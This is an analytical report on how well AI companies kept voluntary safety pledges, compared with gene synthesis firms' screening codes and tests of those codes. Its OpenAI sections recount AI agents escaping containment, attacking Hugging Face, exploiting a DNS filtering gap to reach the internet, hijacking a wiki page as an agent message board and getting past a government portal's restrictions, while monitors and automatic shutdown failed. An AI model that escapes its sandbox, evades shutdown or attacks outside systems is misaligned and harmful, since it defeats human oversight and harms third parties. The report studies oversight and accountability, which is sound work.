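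In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

PauseAI's case on timing is weaker than the letter suggests. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly, but they set no date for the report. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and PauseAI itself accuses the company of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first. Labeling the model experimental was still a poor excuse, because a dangerous model can do the same harm whatever its maker calls it. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the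 public can use it and to set a timetable for future reports.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This is a good defence under the Seoul pledge, which covers only frontier models. It is less convincing under the White House pledge of July 2023, in which OpenAI promised reports on significant new models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The pledge listed GPT-4 among the industry's best, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on the GPT-4 family. OpenAI therefore owed the public a report if the threshold stayed at its July 2023 level, but not if it rose as the industry's best models improved. The company wrote system cards for other major models, so at worst it kept the promise in part.

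xAI fell behind twice. The draft framework that it published in February 2025 promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the date had passed, and the final version appeared in August, about three months late. xAI had meanwhile released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results until xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

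The delay mattered more for Grok 4 than for Gemini because, according to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's own draft. If xAI had published a card on the day of release, it would have had to explain why it went ahead. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI still had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

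A model card published on time can also leave out most of what readers need. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Access for government testers

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies agreed that both should help test new models before and after release. The agreement did not require companies to hand over any particular model by a set date. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. That institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

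In April 2025 Google would not tell Fortune whether the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August a spokesperson told TIME that the institute and other outside testers had tested it. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public, so the results could not have influenced that decision.

PauseAI considers Google's silence an explicit breach of the Seoul promise to explain how, "if at all", governments help assess a model's risks. That seems fair for the months when Google refused to answer, though the pledge does not specify whether a company must explain this for every model. Google probably did not breach the pledge by sharing the model late, because the signatories had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

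Early access can be useful to a company. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the British institute and built special configurations to make the institute's testing easier. Some reports led to product changes, and others led OpenAI to retrain the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and strengthen its monitoring. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but these details are stronger evidence of access than a line in a system card thanking unnamed testers.

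### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team to work on this, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

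That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share.

OpenAI promised alignment research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. The company has bought so much more since then that this amount would be a small part of its present supply, so it may have used that amount on alignment research through other teams. There is strong evidence that the original team was short of computing power, but the four-year promise as a whole cannot be verified because OpenAI has not published accounts of how much alignment research has used.

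OpenAI now publicly estimates that its monitoring systems use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. That is a substantial amount, but monitoring today's models is a different task from the research OpenAI promised to fund.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

The four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 are the best-documented procedural failures at any AI company, because Anthropic searched for them itself. The company said that a three-day delay in one round of tests had let staff improve their methods, and it judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk.

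The flaw in the tests was more serious than the small delay. Some tests did not let the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts, which can make a model look less capable than it is. A framework based on thresholds works only if the measurements are sound. Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate low and said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically.

The company concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. It has since extended its internal channels for reporting violations. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, which could reveal small problems before anyone has to make a formal accusation.

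When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept this promise too, and published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model.

### Thresholds that led to stronger safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said in its announcement that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was safely below the threshold.

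Anthropic added classifiers that check conversations in real time and block detailed help with such weapons. It also said it had put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. No accident or public scandal had forced it to take these steps. This is the clearest case of a voluntary framework changing how a company released a model, though Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier and outsiders could not inspect the controls.

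OpenAI took a similar step that summer, also because of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In June 2025, as its models approached the framework's "High" threshold for biology, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

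Both companies spent money and accepted that the new filters would sometimes block legitimate users, but neither had to withhold its product. The cases show that a threshold can make a company add safeguards, which is an easier test than making it withhold a product.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, from general release in 2026. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Anthropic's policy probably did not require it to withhold Mythos, because the policy's main thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research.

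### Why OpenAI stopped training in 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted that they supported this only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, stopped together, and that no company had offered to go first. Within weeks, OpenAI was unilaterally pausing parts of its work.

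OpenAI made the first pause before any public scandal, after some staff using a model trained for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the company's standard tests had missed. It suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned and published an account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, on 20 July 2026. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised the pause and the disclosure but objected that the company was treating a fundamental fault in the model as a practical problem to contain.

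On the same day, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped the attack, then suspended some training for two weeks.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Before 20 July | Failures during internal use |
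| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | The Hugging Face attack |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both the attack and the threshold |
| One training run, and later all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Run stopped after the escape on 20 September; wider pause announced on 25 September and over on 1 October | An agent's escape to the internet |

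OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The dates suggest that the attack caused the pause, although the announcement mentioned the attack and the Astra findings together, so a reader could easily conclude that the framework had caused it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the start of the pause in late July, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. OpenAI also wrote in *Path to Astra* that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident.

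The framework did cause the narrower pause that began on 7 August. OpenAI referred to the Critical threshold and then listed the steps it was taking "accordingly", including a pause on any Astra work that did not yet meet its new security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused tasks were still on hold.

OpenAI seems to have partly kept its promise to halt development at its highest thresholds, though this is debatable. Its 2025 framework committed it to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it stopped the parts that fell short and let the rest continue under stricter controls. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped while the company was still introducing those controls. OpenAI could answer that the work that continued already met the new standard, but nobody outside the company could check.

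OpenAI wrote that the summer's measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on products continued. Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models as well.

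### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's improvements did not last long. On 20 September, an agent doing a search task in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. In August OpenAI had said that it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes, and it met that target. It had also said that staff were expected to pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they could establish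 within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If an escape to the live internet counted as top priority, as it surely should have, OpenAI missed that deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the stop to its other most capable models. Its report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), gave the reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." No threshold was involved. The company promised to resume only after it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. It also decided to abandon the affected run and begin a new one.

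OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 23 October, it announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to search for ways out of that environment. OpenAI has also built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which directly addresses the failure of 20 September.

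In these cases the rule came after the incident. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework. The framework had concentrated on what a model could do, while the July and September escapes exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's training and testing environments. The framework may still have helped, since staff used to stopping work at a threshold may have found it easier to stop after an accident. But almost any company would have paused after its own software attacked another firm, so the July and September pauses are weak evidence of whether a pledge to pause binds a company.

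OpenAI was slower to disclose some other incidents. For weeks it did not reveal that a model had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board for AI agents, because it was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. An agent also got past restrictions on an Australian government health portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for reporting such events. OpenAI has since begun work on a framework for disclosing them.

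Each verdict below is based on the wording of the promise in force at the time. Where only the company could see what happened, a verdict of "kept" relies on the company's own account.

| Promise | Event | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: report publicly on a model's abilities and risks | Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after release, March to April 2025 | Partly kept | PauseAI; Nolan |
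| Google: explain how governments help assess risks | Confirmed British testing only in August 2025 | Partly kept | PauseAI; TIME |
| OpenAI: report on significant new models | No system card for GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Partly kept, if the pledge covered GPT-4.1 | Nolan |
| xAI: revise its draft framework within three months | Final version about three months late, August 2025 | Partly kept | The Midas Project; Stelling and colleagues |
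| xAI: report publicly on a model's abilities and risks | Grok 4 card six weeks after release, August 2025 | Partly kept | xAI's model card |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Team reportedly went short and closed in May 2024 | Impossible to verify | Fortune, May 2024 |
| Anthropic: test every three months, with a safety margin | Four lapses, disclosed in October 2024 | Partly kept | Anthropic |
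| Anthropic: sabotage reports for more capable models | Report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kept | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards unless it can rule out the danger | Activated for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Kept | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI: stronger safeguards at the High biology threshold | Applied to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, July 2025 | Kept | OpenAI's announcement |
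| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical threshold | Paused only the Astra work that fell short, August 2026 | Partly kept | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: quick alerts and a prompt stop after a serious one | Alert in 15 minutes, manual stop over two hours later, September 2026 | Partly kept | OpenAI; TechSpot |
| OpenAI: resume only after repairs and further attacks on the system | Resumed on 1 October 2026 | Impossible to verify | Prokerala; OpenAI |

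## How gene synthesis companies agreed to screen their orders

Gene synthesis companies have had common screening codes since 2009, so their record is much longer than that of the AI companies. The codes grew out of a competitive dispute in which the two largest suppliers wanted a cheaper standard than the one many of their rivals already met. The cheaper standard failed, but the largest companies then adopted a code that relied mostly on their promise to follow it, with no regular check on whether they did.

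### The alarm of 2006

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Other researchers had produced the virus from cloned DNA two decades earlier, but the Stony Brook team did not need to start with a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) credits the experiment with changing the policy debate. By 2002 a few companies had begun to take precautions. Blue Heron Biotechnology at first checked only its customers, but after the anthrax letters of 2001 it also compared their orders with the genomes of known pathogens.

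In 2004, Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime that carries 25 years to life in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the milder related virus used in the vaccine. Companies also feared, therefore, that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

*The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA in June 2006. Its reporter had asked scientists how to choose the least hazardous fragment possible, and bought 78 of the roughly 185,000 base pairs, or "letters", in the smallpox genome. The order therefore did not show that a customer could buy smallpox, but the story revealed that many companies screened their orders only sometimes or not at all, and it led to calls for regulation.

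That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted to prevent misuse and hoped to discourage lawmakers from passing another statute like the one of 2004. They worked with the FBI to set up a way for companies to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

### Two codes in one month

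Five German companies founded a separate group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*, the IASB's members agreed that they should not compete over biosecurity. Under their draft code, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would examine any worrying match.

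In mid-2009, as the price of synthetic DNA was falling, the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed screening orders without experts, who are expensive. Software would compare each order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update often. This would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough than what many companies were already doing. Other companies objected, and by September the two suppliers had backed down. If they had prevailed, every company that still paid for experts would have had higher costs than the market leaders.

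The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Its five members pledged to adopt it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed. GENEART and Blue Heron declined, although Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that both considered their own screening much the same as the code's. They objected to leaving technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. John Mulligan of Blue Heron predicted that even if firms signed different documents, "it's going to come to the same thing".

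Sixteen days later, GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other large suppliers announced the IGSC and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. The protocol included review by human experts, so DNA2.0 and GENEART had accepted the expense they had tried to avoid. The US government published its draft guidance the following week.

| | IASB code | IGSC protocol | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 November 2009 | 19 November 2009 | Draft 27 November 2009, final October 2010 |
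| Who wrote it | Any company that wished to take part | Five large suppliers, in private | A group of federal agencies |
| Who reviews a worrying match | A human expert | A human expert | The company, by following up with the customer |
| Check on the company | Yearly certification planned, test orders under consideration | Proof of screening on joining | None |

Mulligan was largely right about the content, since the two industry codes differed only in small details, but they differed more in how the companies meant to enforce them. The IASB planned to award a seal of approval that companies could show to customers. It would certify companies every year, hear complaints, and possibly send them fake orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would have regularly tested what companies did, but the IGSC's protocol, which required no such tests, became the industry's main code.

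### The voluntary guidance of 2010

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government require companies to screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. They worried that binding rules would hold back research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, and they thought the technology was changing too quickly for regulation. Issuing guidance also avoided the need to create a regulator.

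The draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gave companies two basic responsibilities: to know who is buying and whether the product is hazardous. Companies were to investigate further if an order's closest match was an organism or toxin on an official control list.

Critics called this "best match" method weaker than either industry code because it ignored dangerous organisms not on the lists. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that preferred cheap screening would adopt the method and others would follow to stay competitive.

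The government kept the method anyway in the final version, Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), explaining that nobody could yet write clear criteria for dangerous sequences outside the lists. It encouraged companies to go further if they could, dropped the draft's minimum length for screening, and extended the guidance to non-commercial suppliers.

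Some in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. Even so, the feared shift to cheap screening does not seem to have happened, at least among IGSC members, who kept expert review in their protocol. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, which found that companies widely followed the guidance although it was voluntary.

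### What happens to an order

In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered about 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus from Blue Heron. The virus causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered in Zambia the year before. The order went through the steps that the codes would soon make standard.

Under the IGSC protocol, a company first asks for the customer's contact details and institution, and checks the customer against government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. It also compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens. Most orders match nothing of concern and go ahead.

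If there is a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it, or accept it only after further checks on the customer. A match alone is no reason to refuse, because researchers who study dangerous viruses need genes from those viruses. Blue Heron's reviewers concluded that the Japanese laboratory had a legitimate purpose, presumably vaccine development, and the company filled the order. By 2010 the company had flagged many pathogenic sequences but had found no customer who meant harm.

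The rules on refusing and reporting orders are less clear. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's announcement left both to members' discretion, but *Issues in Science and Technology* describes a rule requiring members to refuse and report any order that still looked suspicious after further checks on the customer.

Many companies have been unsure what to do about suspicious orders. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023, mostly DNA providers. Seven knew that they could report a suspicious order to the FBI, but only four of them were certain that company procedure called for it. The IGSC runs its own voluntary system for sharing such reports, but only one member mentioned it unprompted. Several interviewees said they had never had anything to report. That may be true, but a company is more likely to mishandle its first suspicious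 order if nobody has decided in advance whom to call.

Members have done better at keeping records, by their own account. The protocol requires them to keep records for at least eight years, which is how long US prosecutors have to bring charges for possessing a biological agent without a legitimate reason. All but one of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed said they kept records at least that long, and eleven said they kept them for at least ten years or had never deleted any.

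### How the protocol changed

When the founders announced the protocol in 2009, they promised to screen orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens. The database did not exist yet, so members used their own in the meantime. The shared database was in use by November 2017, when the consortium published the second version of its protocol. That version required the consortium to update the database every year. The database draws on control lists from the United States and other countries, so it covers more than the 2010 guidance did.

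The 2017 version also tightened the rules on customers, allowing members to supply sequences from regulated pathogens or toxins only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies engaged in legitimate research. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) added that members would sell synthetic genes only to end users they had validated. The 2017 revision let companies use screening methods other than best match and called for human judgement when a result was ambiguous. A smaller update in May 2020 extended screening to mixtures of short DNA strands.

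The consortium said in 2018 that it would keep revising the protocol as international standards changed. It revised the protocol again in 2024, after HHS rewrote its guidance in October 2023. The new guidance defined a sequence of concern as any that could contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not it came from a listed organism. It also addressed the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

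NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper by the staff of a US commission on biotechnology, pointed out that the government's 2023 guidance differed from the industry's 2017 protocol. Both were voluntary, so a company that advertised its compliance with accepted screening standards could have meant either one.

### Membership as enforcement

The IGSC enforces its protocol mainly through its entry test. Kane and Parker found that in late 2023 members still did not have to retake the test, more than a year after EBRC had pointed this out.

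Companies can also join before their screening is complete. Four of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed were already members, although they were new to the business and had not finished setting up their screening. Some may have passed the test with software from an outside supplier before deciding how staff would handle a match.

Seven of the organisations regularly or occasionally evaluated their own screening. The others did not, and some of them argued that automation made evaluation unnecessary or that staff would notice errors when they reviewed flagged orders. Kane and Parker point out that staff who look only at flagged orders can find false alarms but not dangerous orders that the software missed. One company based in Germany had a stronger check because the German authorities audited it, sometimes without notice.

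EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) found that providers had no means of measuring how well their screening systems worked, although an IGSC working group had by then built a prototype set of test sequences. Building such a set was difficult, according to *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, because the biological risks are broad and the definitions of risk are ambiguous. A test needs a list of correct answers, and experts do not fully agree on which sequences screening should flag.

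Members can use the shared database, which saves them from building their own, and they exchange information about threats and changing rules. A company that lost its membership would lose these benefits but could still sell DNA.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

The consortium had five members in 2009 and 23 by April 2022. After it became a non-profit corporation in 2015, it admitted BGI of China, Bioneer of South Korea and its first academic member, the University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). Large companies can become voting members, while smaller companies, universities and non-profits can join as associates.

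The consortium's estimated share of the market has not changed since 2009, when its five founders claimed about 80 percent of world capacity. In January 2018 the consortium said it had "grown to represent" the same share. In 2022 EBRC reported the IGSC's suggestion that its 23 members represented about 80 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, has also repeated the figure.

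The figure could have been right each time if companies outside the consortium grew quickly enough to offset every new member. It seems more likely that people kept repeating an old number. The original was the founders' own estimate, given in a press release that did not explain how they had calculated it. It also measured capacity, not sales or orders.

EBRC treated the share of synthetic DNA that is screened as unknown. The evidence supports only EBRC's rough conclusion that providers who follow the protocol or the US guidance probably make most of the world's synthetic DNA, and that companies with poor or no screening probably ship a significant amount.

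*Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This looks like the remainder after subtracting the IGSC's 80 percent share. If so, the estimate assumes that every member screens every order and that no other company screens any. The second assumption is certainly wrong, because some companies screen without belonging to the consortium.

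### Who pays for screening

Kane and Parker asked companies about the cost of screening but report no sums. Three providers with their own screening databases did not find it too costly. The other established IGSC members noticed the cost, and a few said the main burden was delay, because an order has to wait while a person reviews a match. Seven organisations charged customers for at least part of the cost of screening or of import and export paperwork. Many respondents thought the expense reasonable given the possible consequences of making something dangerous.

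Kane and Parker see this acceptance as a success for the industry's norms. But they approached 56 organisations and 18 took part, of which 15 were IGSC members or the IGSC itself. A company that considered screening a waste of money would probably not have agreed to an interview about it, as the researchers more or less acknowledge.

Screening puts a company at a competitive disadvantage because it must pay for expert review, delay the order and sometimes turn away a sale. Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, warned in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026) that "providers that skip screening may win the order". Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory, which would require Ansa's rivals to pay for it, as Ansa already does. Still, EBRC makes a similar point, that a company's careful review achieves nothing if the customer can get the same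 order filled by a supplier that does not screen. According to NTI, most countries do not require their companies to screen.

AI companies gave much the same reason for weakening their pause pledges. IGSC members have kept their code for 17 years despite this pressure, perhaps partly because the code is less demanding than a pause pledge. Many providers treat screening as an ordinary operating expense, whereas an AI company that paused for a long time could lose its place in the market.

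### Cheaper tools and an international standard

Free software should help if cost keeps some companies from screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of developing tools among the main barriers, along with the difficulty of fitting screening into existing business practices and extending it to more countries. In 2020 NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common international screening tool. This led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which started in 2024 and offers free, open-source software.

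The Secure DNA Project, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, also gives its software away. The software encrypts customers' orders to protect trade secrets, and the project aims to automate screening completely with few false alarms. DNA2.0 and GENEART wanted automated screening in 2009, but other companies rejected it as less capable than what they had. Better software may eventually change that judgement. Free tools save companies the expense of building a system, but for now someone still has to find out whether a customer who orders a dangerous sequence has a good reason.

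IBBIS could also help with the missing retests. EBRC's 2025 report recommended that a trusted third party assess whether companies meet screening standards, and named IBBIS as one of the organisations that could work with companies on independent verification. The IASB had planned yearly certification in 2009.

In March 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a standard that auditors can use to assess gene synthesis companies (ISO, 2024). It sets requirements for producing synthetic genes and controlling their quality, and one section covers biosafety and biosecurity. Following the standard is voluntary, but it comes from an international standards body rather than from the companies that sell the DNA.

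In June 2026, ISO registered a proposal for a third part of the standard, which would give guidance on carrying out the biosecurity section (ISO, 2026). It would cover customer checks, the reporting of suspicious orders, record-keeping and outside oversight. Its intended users include auditors, and it would create no legal obligations.

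## Tests of whether gene synthesis screening works as promised

A gene synthesis company either ships an order or stops it, so an auditor can test its screening without relying on anything the company publishes. In October 2023, biologist Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT ran such a test with the FBI's approval. Of the 38 providers tested, 36 shipped material that they should have questioned, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. Esvelt reported the overall result to a Senate committee (Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

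Companies described their screening very differently from what MIT's test found. In interviews that same autumn, Kane and Parker found that most providers had a "zero-trust" approach to both sequences and customers. The interviews were confidential, so outsiders can't match the answers to the companies in MIT's test. But the IGSC had few enough members that the companies interviewed and the companies tested probably overlapped.

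### Weak code or broken promise?

IGSC members did little better than other companies. One of the 13 members and one of the 25 non-members did not ship the material. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from membership, but more than one member would probably have refused if the code had made a large difference.

The 24 non-members that shipped had made no promise to the IGSC. The 12 members that shipped had agreed to screen every order and every customer, but verifying whether they did would require their internal records. A member's software may have found no match, a reviewer may have approved an order that the software flagged, or staff may have skipped a check. Only a skipped check would clearly break the promise to screen. If the software found no match, the member could have followed every step of the protocol and still shipped the material.

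Members had also promised to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine institutions engaged in legitimate research. Because this promise is about who receives the DNA, following the right steps is a weaker defence. A member could argue that it can apply the rule only to sequences its screening recognises. Even so, the 12 kept this promise only partly at best.

The MIT team concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use that month had failed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Esvelt blamed the rules more than individual companies. In an article on the test, he argued that companies should screen all orders and ship hazardous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved. He also asked Congress to set up an independent board to decide which laboratories should have access to such sequences. Esvelt works at the MIT Media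 Lab, where the Secure DNA Project began, so he is not a neutral judge of rival screening systems, though this does not affect the count of companies that shipped.

Esvelt described the industry's position to the senators: companies did not want to sell harmful DNA to people without authorisation, but nobody could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. The IGSC had itself asked Congress for regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still cites the industry's support as one reason mandatory screening has gained political momentum.

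This reply explains why a company might misjudge a customer. It is a less convincing defence of companies that asked no questions, because under the protocol members were already supposed to follow up on worrying orders and could refuse any order.

No government required screening in early 2023, as Hoffmann, Diggans, Densmore and colleagues (2023) noted in *Safety by design*. US law controls some sequences, and a provider can be liable for supplying one to a customer without authorisation. But Esvelt testified that everything his team and the companies had done was "perfectly legal", so a regulator had no violation to punish, even where a company had broken its own code.

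People also disagree about how dangerous such a failure is. Epstein and colleagues cite specialists who argue that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and much of the necessary skill is hard to learn from written instructions. Esvelt believes thousands of people already have the skill. If the specialists are right, a screening failure is less likely to lead to an attack, but it still breaks the commitment made in the code.

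### What changed afterwards

The IGSC published version 3.0 of its protocol in September 2024, two months after Esvelt's testimony. The new version gives members more advice on judging whether a customer is legitimate. It also forbids them to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the end users and show that those users comply with the rules. The consortium said it wanted to match recent government policy, so it is unclear how much the MIT test influenced the revision.

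The government also planned tests. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out how to check that companies met the government's requirements. By January 2025, NIST had a draft guide and a test set, according to EBRC, but President Trump rescinded the order that month. Epstein and colleagues say that by then neither agency had produced the methods the order called for.

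The 2024 federal screening framework relied on providers to attest to their own compliance. Each company had to sign a statement, renew it every year and name a contact. If a company stopped complying, it had to tell customers within three days. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security collected the statements on a public list.

These statements can contain very little. On its *sequence screening* page, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests that it complies with the framework "according to" Biden's order, which is no longer in force. The company promises to update the page "as soon as possible" if it stops complying, a looser deadline than the framework's three days.

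The advocacy group ARI argued in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that reliance on self-attestation had "permitted dangerous gaps". It called for outside audits and for tests of how companies handle suspicious sequences and customers. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* had also recommended regular audits, because the IGSC checked its members only when they joined.

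### A shared test with disputed answers

An IGSC working group had already begun to build a common test. Between March and September 2023, four developers of screening tools (Aclid, Battelle, NTI and Raytheon BBN) and two DNA companies, Twist and IDT, produced a prototype, which they describe in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. The developers ran their tools on thousands of sequences from viruses that infect livestock, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, and the fungi that cause valley fever.

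The working group then sorted the answers into four categories:

- Flag: at least one tool flagged the sequence for human review, and none cleared it.
- No flag: at least two tools cleared the sequence, and none flagged it.
- Optional flag: no tool flagged or cleared the sequence, but it occurs only in a regulated pathogen.
- Undetermined: the tools contradicted one another, and the experts could not settle the matter by discussion.

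| Group | Sequences on which the tools were consistent | Share of those that were only "optional flag" | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock viruses | All | None | None |
| Tularaemia bacterium | 88.9% | More than a third | 11.1% |
| Valley fever fungi | 98.4% | Nearly five-sixths | 1.7% |

The second column makes the tools' results look more conclusive than they were. For the fungi, the tools usually gave the same inconclusive result, neither flagging nor clearing the sequence. They gave a definite result for only about a sixth of the fungal sequences and fewer than 60 percent of the bacterial ones.

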